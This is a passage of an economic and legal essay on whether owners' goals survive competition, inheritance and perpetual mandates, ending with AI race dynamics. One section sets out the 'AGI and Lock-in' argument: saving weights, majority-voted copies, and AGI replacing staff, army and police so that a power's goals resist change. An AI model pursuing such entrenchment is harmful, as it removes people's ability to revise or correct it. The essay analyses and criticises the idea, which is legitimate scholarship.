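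Owners can also choose their heirs. Suppose the fidelity is 0.24 and an owner's wish for growth is two standard deviations above average. Her typical child's wish for growth is 0.48 standard deviations above average. If she has two children who otherwise differ independently, the one with the stronger wish is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above. Leaving everything to that child would raise the fidelity to about 0.5 and the limit to S, but she would have to judge her children correctly and be willing to disinherit one of them.

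### Why minorities may pass on more

Parents with unusual goals may put more effort into passing them on. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), Bisin and Verdier modelled parents with "imperfect empathy", who love their children but judge the children's choices by the parents' own tastes. Ana, for instance, would worry about a daughter who preferred wetlands to money, even if the daughter were happy.

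In the model, a parent succeeds in passing on a trait directly with probability d. Otherwise the child copies a random member of society, and a fraction q of society has the parent's trait. The chance that the child ends up with the trait is therefore

d + (1 − d) × q

Parents can raise d, the chance that they pass their trait on directly, by making more effort. If the cost of that effort is half the square of d, a parent who values success at v chooses d = v × (1 − q), where q is the share of people with the parent's trait. For a given v, parents in a small minority therefore make more effort than parents whose trait nearly everyone shares, because their children are less likely to pick up the trait from other people.

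Suppose that 5% of people want growth above all and value passing this on at 0.3, while everyone else values passing on other goals at 0.6. Growth-seeking parents pass on their goal directly 28.5% of the time, compared with 3% for other parents. Growth-seekers therefore become more common, but as they do, they make less effort to pass on their goal. Their share stops rising at one third of the population, because both groups then succeed directly 20% of the time.

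Selection alone would lead to a different result. If both groups had the same fixed d and growth-seekers had twice as many children, they would eventually make up the whole population. With effort that responds to the mix, the same advantage raises them only from one third to one half. Bisin and Verdier's model thus keeps a variety of goals in existence even when one of them has a permanent advantage in fitness. (Fitness here means the number of children. The same equation would apply to capital only if heirs copied role models in proportion to their wealth.)

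In *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), Bisin and Verdier argue that members of ethnic and religious minorities also protect their traits by searching harder for spouses like themselves. By the German figures, a spouse who fully shares the owner's attitude would raise the fidelity of transmission from 0.24 to 0.32.

The protection disappears if parents need help from their surroundings. In another version of the model, a child takes on the parent's trait directly only if a randomly chosen role model has it too. With the same values of 0.3 and 0.6, growth-seekers would then die out unless they started as more than two thirds of the population. Which version fits may depend on the family. *Cultural Transmission and Socialization Spillovers in Education* finds, in data on American children, that when children mix with similar children, highly educated parents put more effort into their education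 and less educated parents put in less. The data concern schooling, but they suggest that rich parents with unusual goals might struggle to pass them on unless they can surround their children with like-minded families.

### Firstborn sons and company profits

An heir who shares the owner's goal may still lack the skill to pursue it. Comparing companies run by heirs with other companies would not reveal this, because families may choose a child to run the company when its prospects are good and an outsider when it is in trouble. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) avoids this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's firstborn child, which is a matter of chance.

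One study covered 5,334 changes of chief executive in Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. A relative took over in 39% of cases if the departing chief executive's firstborn was a son, and in 29.4% if it was a daughter. Before the change, the two groups of companies were similar in size, age and profitability. Afterwards, profits as a percentage of assets fell by about one percentage point more in the group with firstborn sons.

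The child's sex changed the kind of successor in only about a tenth of the companies. If the successor explains the whole gap, the effect on those companies must be about ten times the gap. Other versions of the calculation give smaller effects, and Bennedsen and colleagues conclude that a family successor lowers profitability by at least four percentage points. The companies did not recover in the following years. The estimate applies to families whose choice depended on the child's sex, and families that would have promoted a relative anyway may have had better candidates.

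Average profitability was 6.5% of assets. Ignoring interest and tax, a company that reinvested all its profits for thirty years would grow 6.6-fold at that rate, compared with 2.1-fold at 2.5%. So wanting a child to run the company is an expensive goal. But owners can avoid the cost by keeping their shares and hiring somebody else to run it. When Bennedsen and colleagues looked only at companies where the family stayed on the board, outsiders outperformed relatives by about the same margin.

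Outsiders were more likely than relatives to have been to college and to have run a company before. Obedient AI managers could supply such skills to any heir. Family fortunes would then depend less on the heirs' talent, so differences in what heirs want would explain more of the differences in how fast those fortunes grow.

### How fortunes disperse

The Danish chief executives who had children had 2.2 on average. If Ana's capital is split equally among 2.2 heirs after thirty years, it has to grow by about 2.7% a year for each of them to be as rich as she was. Division alone doesn't weaken her goal, because ten cousins who each hold a tenth of her capital and want what she wanted have the same weight in the Price equation as one owner with all of it. But division makes it easier for the family to lose corporate control, because the cousins may vote differently.

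Spending can reduce a family's share much faster. Cornelius Vanderbilt, an American railway magnate, left about $100 million in 1877, most of it to one son, who roughly doubled it in eight years. Later generations spent much of the money on mansions. People remember such stories because they are spectacular, so we can't tell from them how often heirs squander a fortune.

Lists of rich people are also an uncertain guide to how fast fortunes disperse. In 1982, about $75 million was enough to make Forbes magazine's first list of the 400 richest Americans. By 2024 it took $3.3 billion. A family that started with $75 million and grew it by 8% a year would have had about $1.9 billion by then, but would still have dropped off the list. Counting the names that disappear therefore exaggerates the speed. Looking back from today's old fortunes understates it, because that approach leaves out every family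 that lost its money.

A better study would follow all the heirs of a fixed group of rich people and record what they spent and gave away. It would also have to treat gifts separately from losses. Money that Ana's daughter gives to charity leaves the family, but it may serve her goal well. Bruno's fortune will be gone the year his telescope goes up, because he wants to spend it all on the telescope.

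### Heirs who keep the assets and the advisers

Heirs may also continue an owner's strategy without sharing the goal. Suppose Ana's son would rather sail than get richer, but he never changes the instructions she gave her AI. Her capital keeps compounding, at least until he starts spending it.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that 70% of heirs leave such instructions alone and the rest follow their own wishes with a fidelity of 0.24. The overall fidelity of the strategy is then about 0.77, and the limit on accumulated change rises from 0.32 S to 3.4 S. Inertia could therefore matter more than family resemblance even if some heirs changed the instructions.

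Inherited wealth can also change behaviour by itself. In *Twin Picks*, a study of Swedish twins' investments, Calvet and Sodini (2013) found that people put a larger share of their money into risky assets as they become wealthier. An heir might therefore invest more boldly because she is now rich, which an outsider could mistake for a goal passed from parent to child.

This counter-case weakens the conclusion that inheritance erases most of selection's effect. But only Ana's strategy persists in it, and once the son decides to spend the money, his own goal determines what it buys. Competition would then have favoured Ana's instructions without any lasting gain for her goal. An obedient AI might also end the inertia sooner than a human adviser would, by asking the son what he wants.

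### What longer lives would change

Longer lives would mean fewer successions. If Ana and Carla start with equal capital, Ana holds 80% of their combined wealth after thirty years and 94% after sixty. If each died and an heir took over after thirty years, most of the difference in goals between the two sides would disappear at that point.

An owner's goals can also change during her lifetime. Suppose their difference from the average shrinks by 1% a year. She keeps 74% of it after thirty years and 37% after a century. She would take about 142 years to lose as much as a family loses in one succession with a fidelity of 0.24. At 5% a year, the same loss would take only 28 years, about one generation. The effect of longer lives therefore depends on how stable goals are in old age.

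Ageing could also move every owner in the same direction. In the German survey, having two bold parents went with about as much extra willingness to take risks as being 15 years younger. Some of that age difference may reflect when people were born. If the rest is due to ageing, and the trend continues in longer lives, very old owners would become more cautious. Those who started out bold might still be bolder than others their age, in which case selection would still have differences to act on.

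## Legal and historical records of lasting mandates

Bruno can leave a mandate for others to carry out, so he doesn't need a very long life or a child who loves telescopes. Wealthy people have left such mandates for centuries, and there is a long record of what happens once their authors can no longer defend them.

### Legal forms that can outlast a founder

The most familiar form is the company, which doesn't end when its founder dies. Its charter can state a purpose, but shareholders can usually vote to change that purpose. In a trust, trustees own the assets and must use them as the trust deed directs, and the beneficiaries can sue them if they don't. A charitable trust serves a general purpose such as education, so a public official (in the United States, usually a state's attorney general) enforces it instead. A foundation of the kind common in northern Europe is a legal person with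 a board and a charter but no owners, so nobody can sell it or demand dividends.

Bruno's telescope and Dev's wetland could both qualify as charitable purposes, but Ana's wish to be as rich as possible could not. Courts in England and America traditionally refused to enforce a private trust that served a purpose instead of people, because nobody would have the right to complain if the trustees ignored it. They made exceptions for the care of pets and graves. Delaware and several other places now allow such "purpose trusts", but for most of legal history Ana's goal, which competition would favour most, was one of the hardest to write into a perpetual mandate.

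### Limits on control after death

English judges began to develop the rule against perpetuities in 1682. In its classic form, a gift is valid only if somebody's right to it is certain to be either confirmed or ruled out no later than 21 years after the death of a person who was alive when the gift took effect. If Ana leaves her capital to her first descendant who wins a Nobel Prize, the gift fails at once, because the first winner might be born 300 years from now. In practice, the rule limits private control to roughly a century.

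England switched to a fixed period of 125 years in 2009. Several American states, which compete for the business of managing trusts, allow up to 1,000 years or set no limit for most kinds of property. Charitable trusts can last forever in both countries.

Other rules restrict growth. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune of about £600,000 to grow untouched until all his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons then living had died. Some people calculated that the fund would reach tens of millions of pounds, and in 1800 an alarmed Parliament limited such accumulation, usually to 21 years. But litigation and poor management consumed most of the fund's growth, and the heirs who received the money in the 1850s got little more than Thellusson had left.

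American grant-making foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. If Bruno's fortune belonged to one, it would grow only about as fast as Carla's.

Courts can also alter the purpose itself. Under the doctrine of cy-près ("as near as possible"), a judge can redirect a charitable trust to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or impracticable. Many American states now also allow this if the original purpose has become wasteful. Trustees can amend the deed themselves if it gives them that power.

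### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark has some of the best data on how long mandates last. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts about 400 economically significant foundations that own companies such as Maersk and Novo Nordisk, and attributes 10% of Danish private business to them. A founder typically gives the foundation the company's shares and a charter that makes keeping the company its most important task.

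In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared 394 firms owned by such foundations with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive beyond the age of 40, compared with 10% of the others. This comparison overstates the advantage of foundation ownership, because a typical founder might hand over a company some 30 years after starting it, and companies that failed before then never became foundation-owned.

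However, the gap remains among older companies. Of those that reach age 30, about 70% of the foundation-owned firms and 20% of the others still exist at 60. If the risk of disappearing were constant, these figures would imply half-lives of about 58 and 13 years. At those rates, roughly 3% of the foundation-owned firms and practically none of the others would last another three centuries.

After allowing for size, profit and industry, the odds that a firm would close or merge in a given year were about 36% lower under foundation ownership. Compared with family firms alone, the odds were about 29% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Over a decade, a binding charter may not protect a company much better than a family's attachment to it. Thomsen and colleagues also warn that founders may choose foundations for companies that were already likely to last. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues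 (2019) later disclosed in a *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations had helped fund the research.

Foundation-owned firms borrow less, which makes them safer. But foundations are reluctant to give up control by issuing new shares, so their firms can grow only about as fast as their profits allow. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that German foundation-owned firms performed slightly worse financially than comparable firms. The review *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) describes the model more favourably, as financially sustainable. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a comparison across 28 countries in which such firms scored about eight points higher on environmental and social measures and stayed financially competitive.

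Even a small disadvantage would matter over such long lives. A firm that grows one percentage point a year more slowly than an otherwise identical rival would be little more than half the rival's size after 58 years.

### The Ford Foundation, the Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation

An institution can survive for a century while its purpose changes. Statistics on closures don't show such changes, so we have to look at particular mandates. The most famous dispute concerns the Ford Foundation.

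Henry Ford and his family set up the Ford Foundation in 1936. EBSCO's *Ford Foundation* explains that a new tax on large estates threatened their fortune. To pay it, the family would have had to sell so many shares that they would lose control of the car company, so they gave most of the shares to the foundation and kept the voting rights. *This Day In History* quotes the foundation's vague original mission, to give money for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare".

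The Ford Foundation later became known for liberal causes that its conservative founder would probably have hated. His grandson, Henry Ford II, resigned as a trustee in December 1976. In his resignation letter, quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, he complained that many people in philanthropy had forgotten that "the foundation is a creature of capitalism". *Stars and Stripes* (1977) reported that the staff discussed the letter widely but that it had no lasting effect. Many of the staff thought he should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly.

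Critics often call this the betrayal of a donor. The legal scholar Joel Fleishman disagrees in HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2018), because Henry Ford II himself had appointed the committee that drafted the foundation's broad mission and had played the main part in choosing its leaders. The foundation fully achieved the narrower goal of keeping the company in the family. The family and the foundation have since reconciled, according to Fortune (2024).

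Beryl Buck's instructions were much more specific. When she died in 1975, she left shares in an oil company to the San Francisco Foundation, to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin, a rich county north of the city. The shares seemed to be worth about $10 million. Then Shell bought the oil company, and by the mid-1980s the Buck Trust held around $400 million. The foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, arguing that Buck could not have foreseen such a sum. The judge refused in 1986, holding that cy-près doesn't apply just because the money could do more good elsewhere. The foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took it over.

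Albert Barnes, who made his money from an antiseptic, left even more detailed instructions. He built a gallery and art school near Philadelphia for his Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses, and ordered that after his death every picture stay where he had hung it. He also confined the endowment to safe bonds, and inflation eroded their value after he died in 1951. By the end of the century, the Barnes Foundation was short of money. Three other charities offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved to the centre of Philadelphia, whose art establishment Barnes had despised. A judge approved the move in 2004. The pictures now hang several miles from the original gallery, in copies of its rooms and in the same arrangement.

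### Why mandates drift

Interpretation mattered most in Ford's case, because almost any good cause serves "the public welfare". Buck named a county, whose borders leave little to interpret. A precise mandate is harder to reinterpret but also harder to adapt, as Barnes's rule about bonds showed.

Staff turnover adds to the effect of a vague text. Suppose each generation of trustees chooses successors who keep 90% of its difference from ordinary opinion. After ten generations, only about 35% of the founder's difference is left, even though nobody appointed a trustee who seemed unsuitable. John Olin, an American industrialist who had seen what happened at the Ford Foundation, avoided this problem by ordering his conservative foundation to spend all its money instead of lasting forever, and it closed in 2005.

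Changing circumstances can make a mandate hard to carry out even if everyone stays loyal to it. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. For 200 years, the cities were to lend the money to young craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. As apprenticeships became rare, the managers increasingly had to find other uses for the funds. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's to about $2 million. The funds had the same instructions and starting capital, so Franklin's goal cannot explain why Boston's grew more than twice as large.

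The remaining cause is capture, in which outsiders gain the power to direct the mandate. The three charities controlled the money that the Barnes Foundation needed, though they never owned Barnes's pictures. Capture is the cause most closely related to selection, because an institution left poor by its mandate depends on richer ones.

### How AI could prevent drift

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work people do, could remove most of these causes. They argued that an institution with AGI could keep pursuing almost any set of goals for millions of years or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant world power that wants to fix a constitution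 permanently.

The first step is to store the goal exactly. A written deed preserves words, but their meaning depends on readers, who change over time. The world power would instead train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then save the AGI's weights, which would contain an interpretation as well as the text.

Next, the institution has to protect the saved version from damage, so it stores copies in several places. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption each year, and the institution compares all the copies annually and restores any that differ from the majority. A single copy would almost certainly not last 1,000 years. With three copies, the chance that a majority is corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%, so the original has a 74% chance of lasting 1,000 years. With seven copies, the chance of lasting that long is above 99.9%.

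Over the years, the AIs that do the daily work will meet new situations and learn from them, which could change their goals. The institution can therefore reload the original version from time to time and ask whether it still approves of them. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Similarly, Bruno's trustees could consult a model of him whenever the deed was unclear.

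The last step is to replace human staff. An institution run by copies of one AGI wouldn't have to recruit anyone with different opinions, and its officials wouldn't retire. If such AIs also made up the army and the police, there would be little risk of a rebellion from within.

MacAskill adds reasons to expect fewer shocks from outside. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, and new inventions would stop upsetting society once people had discovered nearly everything. He also thinks a government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

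How long a government is likely to last depends on its risk of failure at each stage. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten, which would take it past 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance that it never falls is about 81%.

Exact mandates would pass on goals more faithfully than families do, so selection between goals such as Ana's and Dev's could continue for as long as they kept competing. But MacAskill's main example is a power with no serious rivals, so competition has ended. The lasting goal would be whichever one that power happened to hold at the time, whether or not it favours growth.

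### Objections to the lock-in argument

No mandate covers every choice its trustees will face. Suppose that in 2090 Bruno's trustees can build either a giant telescope on a mountain or ten thousand small ones in space that work as one. He never said which he would prefer. A model of Bruno could answer, but its answer may depend on what the trustees tell it first. If the model stays exactly as he was in 2030, it may not understand the options, but if it spends sixty years learning astronomy, it may no longer want what he wanted. Asking the 2030 version to approve the later one helps only if the 2030 version can understand what it is approving.

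Copying doesn't protect against mistakes in the original. If training left the AGI with a slightly wrong idea of the goal, all seven copies will share the mistake, and the annual comparison won't detect it. The argument also depends on AIs following their instructions over very long periods, while today's agents can lose instructions within a single task.

A change in the law can also end a mandate. Before the Reformation, thousands of wealthy English people endowed chantries, leaving land to pay priests to pray for their souls forever. The instructions were simple, and the priests believed in the work. In 1547, Parliament declared such prayers superstitious and gave the land to the Crown. The priests had interpreted the mandate correctly until the end, so better interpretation would not have saved the chantries. An AI trustee would face the same risk unless it also controlled the government.

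Rivals can take the assets without changing any law. Forethought replies that defence might become so much easier than attack that even weak owners could keep what they have, especially if they settle separate star systems. Throughout history, people eventually developed weapons that could breach every fortress, though MacAskill expects this pattern to end once there are no more weapons to invent. Until then, Dev is particularly vulnerable because the money he spends on the wetland isn't available to defend it.

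Some people who take lock-in seriously are unsure of it. Holden Karnofsky's essays on the "most important century" relied partly on the idea, but he named it as one of their weakest points in *Weak point in "most important century"* and called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". People in power might always be able to change course but never want to, and the values that last may include rules for their own revision. On this view, the framers of the US Constitution have already had some success, since their values have survived for about 250 years in a modified but recognisable form.

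### AI trustees and directors under current law

An AI cannot currently hold the office Bruno would want to give it. A trustee must be able to own property, and no major legal system treats an AI as a person who can. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that explicitly deny AI legal personhood. Delaware requires every company director to be human, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director.

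The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has suggested a way around this. A person could set up an American limited liability company, write an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept such a company.

Bruno's human trustees can ask an AI for advice on everything, but they have a legal duty to use their own judgement and to act on it if they disagree with the AI. They therefore cannot promise in advance to sign whatever it decides. Turnover among the trustees could therefore still cause drift, even when an AI does nearly all the work.

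The AI company Anthropic has a mandate of this kind. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the company's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose holds a special class of shares, which give the trustees no significant financial return but carry the right to elect some of the company's directors. The number was to rise in stages from one of five to three. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust have been in the majority since Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, joined the board.

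The design addresses some of the old causes of drift. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes capture by investors harder. But they serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company some influence over who oversees it. Two of the first five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left within about a year. The purpose is also closer to Ford's "public welfare" than to Buck's restriction to one county, because reasonable trustees could disagree about almost any major decision it is supposed to guide.

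Anthropic deliberately made the arrangement possible to change. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company calls it an experiment and explains that the trustees can agree on amendments with the board or with the other shareholders. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority increases as the trust gains power. This protects the company if the original design turns out to be a mistake. It also means that replacing the trustees with perfectly faithful AIs would not make the mandate permanent.

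## Experiments and cases on imitation and foresight

A mandate has to work without its author, but a living owner can respond when a rival pulls ahead. Most of the examples so far kept each owner's behaviour fixed while the shares of capital shifted. Suppose instead that Dev responds after losing several auctions. He could save like Ana and return to the wetland later, if it survives that long. He could stop caring about the wetland and start wanting what Ana wants. Or he could campaign for a law that makes everyone pay to drain land, which would slow Ana down.

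If owners copy the fastest-growing strategy but keep their own goals, their growth rates converge and selection among the goals stops. If owners who fall behind adopt the goals of those ahead, the mix of goals shifts faster than it would from differences in growth alone. New rules can change which goals slow an owner's growth, and so can even reverse the direction of selection.

### Imitation in proportion to success

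In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996; journal version 1998), the economist Karl Schlag worked out how people should copy each other when they know very little. Each person sees what one other person did and how well it just turned out, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the payoffs of the available actions. The best such rule is never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

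Suppose a fraction p of owners use strategy A and the rest use B. One owner of each type meet, having earned a and b, and Δ is the largest difference that can occur. If a is larger, the B-user switches with probability (a − b)/Δ. If b is larger, the A-user switches with probability (b − a)/Δ. In both cases the expected net movement towards A is (a − b)/Δ, which is negative when b is larger. Good and bad luck average out over many meetings, so only the average payoffs of the two strategies, πA and πB, matter. In a large population, the fraction using A therefore changes by

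change in p = p(1 − p)(πA − πB)/Δ

Now suppose that nobody copies anyone, and that capital invested by strategy A grows at a rate gA while the rest grows at gB. If p is A's share of capital, then for small growth rates

change in p = p(1 − p)(gA − gB)

Apart from the constant Δ, this is the same equation, which biologists call the replicator equation. Strategies can therefore spread as if by selection without any owner dying or going bankrupt.

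Copying can also spread a practice much faster than differences in growth can. Suppose that some owners reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while the others reinvest half and grow by 5%. They compare results once a year, on a scale from 0 to 10%. Copying raises the share of owners who reinvest everything from 10% to 90% in nine years. Differences in growth alone would take about 94 years to raise these owners' share of capital from 10% to 90%. In the Price equation, this copying counts towards the transmission term, because each owner keeps her own capital and changes only how she uses it.

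Whether imitation spreads the better strategy depends on the exact copying rule. Schlag showed that copying anyone who did better can spread the worse one. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 10. A safe strategy always yields 4, while a risky one yields 10 with a probability of 45% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. When users of the two strategies meet, the safe user switches 45% of the time and the risky user switches 55% of the time, so the safe strategy spreads. Under proportional copying, those probabilities are 27% and 22%, so the risky strategy spreads by a net five percentage points. Under another of Schlag's rules, people ignore the other person's result and copy whomever they meet with a probability that rises the worse they did themselves. The net movement toward the risky strategy is the same.

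Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a short proof of the equivalence for games, in which a strategy's payoff depends on what others do. He also shows that the population no longer follows the replicator equation if the probability of copying is not proportional to the difference in payoffs. A popular alternative is an S-shaped curve, where small differences have some effect and very large ones have hardly more than large ones.

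Imitation and growth can also favour different strategies. The bet described earlier, which gains 50% or loses 40% each year, returns 5% on average but ruins almost everyone who keeps making it. Proportional copying depends on average yearly results, so people would switch to the bet from a safe investment that returns 3%. They would keep copying last year's winners, although anyone who stuck with the bet would typically lose about 5% a year.

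The people in Schlag's model have no ultimate goals beyond the payoff, so his result concerns strategies. It applies to goals only if people who copy what another person does also come to want what that person wants.

### A management experiment in Indian textile firms

In Schlag's model, people always see exactly what the other person did. Firms often do not, and an experiment near Mumbai shows how much this can slow imitation. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) offered free consulting to 17 family-owned firms that wove cotton cloth. The study covered 28 of the firms' plants, and consultants spent a month at each of some of these plants, recommending improvements. In randomly chosen firms, they then stayed four more months to help introduce up to 38 standard practices, such as sorting defects by type, servicing looms before they broke down and keeping track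 of yarn stocks. Most plants already recorded defects before the consulting, but few used the records.

The plants that got the extra help adopted another 38% of the practices, or about 14 each. Those that got only the recommendations adopted 12%, or four to five. In the first year, productivity rose 17% in the plants with extra help compared with the others. The estimated gain in profit was about $325,000 per plant a year, which roughly doubled their profits.

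Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. An earlier draft (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) adds that many firms had not known that such practices existed or what they could achieve. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, partly because better-managed firms had too few trusted managers to expand.

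*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports the share of the 38 practices in use when some of the same researchers returned in 2017.

| Plants | Before, 2008 | After, 2011 | Follow-up, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Recommendations only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants that received help had lost 40% of their gain, and by the researchers' count had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The others had lost two thirds of a smaller gain. The helped firms still had many more looms per worker, from which Bloom and colleagues estimate that their output per worker was about 35% higher. (With only 17 firms, all of these figures are rough.)

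In the helped plants, well over half of the lost practices were dropped because of a new plant manager. Others disappeared when the owners became too busy or decided that a practice was not worth the trouble. Practices that were common in the industry before the experiment lasted better than unusual ones.

The practices spread easily within firms. Some firms that received help had other plants where the consultants never worked, and by 2017 these used as many of the practices as the plants with consultants. But the researchers found no case of a comparison firm learning from a firm that had received help. Between 2011 and 2017, comparison plants added only about one practice each, mostly by copying firms outside the experiment.

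A strategy that roughly doubled profits spread wherever one owner could order its use, but hardly at all between rivals. People can copy a practice in proportion to its success only if they can see both the success and its cause. Copies of an AI manager could bring a practice to all of a firm's plants at once, and the firm would not lose it when somebody resigned, but a rival would still have to find out what the practice was. If rivals buy the same AI manager, they might get the practice along with it.

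The families kept control of their firms throughout, and as far as anyone knows their goals did not change. Owners seem able to change how they make money in a few months without changing what they want it for.

### Experiments on competition and morals

Competition might also change how people treat others, which is closer to a change of goal. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, gave German students a real choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the researchers paid to care for those that participants saved. Of the participants who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 and let their mouse die.

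Other participants traded. If a seller with a mouse and a buyer agreed on a price, they divided €20 between them and the mouse died. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 76% in markets with several buyers and sellers. Falk and Szech suggested that traders can share the guilt, see others trading too and concentrate on the bargaining instead of the mouse.

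Another difference, according to *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023) by Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, is that traders had gone through many rounds, while participants who decided alone had chosen only once. When people decided alone but repeatedly, their moral conduct declined as well. Bartling and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to repetition, not to the market.

This matters a great deal for deciding whether to blame markets, but less for owners, because competition makes them face the same choice every quarter. A company that refuses a profitable but harmful contract may receive the same offer next year, when it can compare its results with a rival's.

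A much larger project suggests that the average effect of competition is small. Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design experiments, randomly selected 45 of the 95 proposals, and assigned 18,123 online participants among them. On average, competition made behavior less moral by about 0.09 standard deviations. The increase from 46% to 72% in the mouse experiment corresponds to about 0.7 standard deviations. An effect of 0.09 would have raised the 46% to only about 49%.

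The results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that this variation was about 1.6 times the typical standard error of one experiment. With around 400 participants per design, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.16 in the true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in about three designs out of ten. A single striking experiment, such as the one with mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

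It is also unclear whether the participants' goals changed. A seller who accepts €5 may care about mice as much as ever but expect the buyer to find another seller otherwise. An experimenter could test this by giving former traders a private choice. If they behaved like people who had never traded, competition would have changed their strategy but not their goals.

### The case for foresight

Owners can often change the rules of their market, which the students could not do. An owner who sees a threat to her goal years ahead has several ways to protect it.

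Bruno can be patient. If he reinvests everything and builds his telescope at the end, competition does not favor Ana over him. How widely this works depends on whether well-meaning owners can copy any rival's strategy, which Paul Christiano (2019) called the "strategy-stealing assumption". Bruno can also fix his goal in a mandate or in an AI's instructions. Finally, he can make a deal with his rivals. If all four owners dislike spending their lives on accumulation, they could agree to slow down together, and nobody's share would fall.

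The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) thinks that competition can favour such deals. In a keynote at a workshop on life after AGI, he argued that much of what people call human values, including kindness and a sense of justice, evolved because groups that cooperated did better than individuals who fought each other. He also pointed to plankton, which are very diverse despite extreme competition. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, much as owners might form a coalition against whoever is about to win.

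Millidge wrote that for this to work, the parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, a memory of past conduct, good communication and a way to punish cheating. Power can be somewhat unequal, because an owner stronger than any one rival may still be weaker than all of them together. He expected AI systems to meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they could inspect each other's workings and remember a betrayal indefinitely.

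One commenter on the talk replied that such cooperation may not last, because a strategic agent that cooperates only when it benefits will stop as soon as it no longer does, unlike people who value friendship for its own sake and remain friends when it stops being useful. If so, a deal among far-sighted owners protects their goals only while each of them still benefits.

### How foresight can speed up a race

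The value of keeping such a deal can be calculated. Suppose two AI companies each gain 3 a month while both train their systems cautiously, and 1 a month while both race. A company that races in secret gains 5 a month until the other notices, and after that both race for good. Let d be the chance that the contest is still undecided a month later, and k the number of months that cheating goes unnoticed. Staying cautious pays if

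3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k

which means that d^k has to be at least one half.

| Months before the other company notices | Lowest monthly chance of the contest continuing at which caution pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 12 | 94% |

Inspections help because they reduce k, but foresight can also reduce d. Companies that expect one of them to win outright within months have less reason to keep a deal, because they have little to lose if it breaks down. If there is a 10% chance each month that some company wins, caution is worthwhile only if cheating is detected within about six months. If the chance is 20%, cheating has to be detected within three.

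A known end date is even worse for a deal. If the deal expires in December, nobody has anything to lose by cheating in December. Everyone can see that, so they have no reason to keep to the deal in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Companies that don't look that far ahead might keep the deal for longer.

Rivals also have to agree on the terms. A company in the lead would want everyone to stop where they are, while one that is behind would want time to catch up first. Both may prefer almost any deal to a race, but still race because each is holding out for better terms.

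Some owners would also knowingly trade later control for power now. If an owner values each year 5% less than the year before, control over his company fifty years from now is worth only about 8% as much to him as control today. He might gladly accept money now from investors who will direct the company after his death. Such trades would tend to give patient owners control of the distant future, because they value it enough to pay for it, but only when the buyer is an owner. If someone instead gives an AI a free hand after his death in return for faster growth now, no owner gets the later control.

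Protecting a goal can also slow growth. Suppose that Bruno tests each new AI model for months before he lets it manage the telescope fund, while a rival who doesn't care what her successors want installs each one immediately. If the delay lowers Bruno's growth from 10% to 9.5% a year, he has 13% less than she does after thirty years. Competition would then favour goals that need little protection, such as the wish that someone, no matter who, should keep accumulating wealth. The effect would disappear if testing barely slowed growth, or if untested models sometimes caused their owners large losses.

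### AI developers in 2026

The leading AI developers are a natural test case for both arguments because they are few, well informed and openly worried about where their competition is heading.

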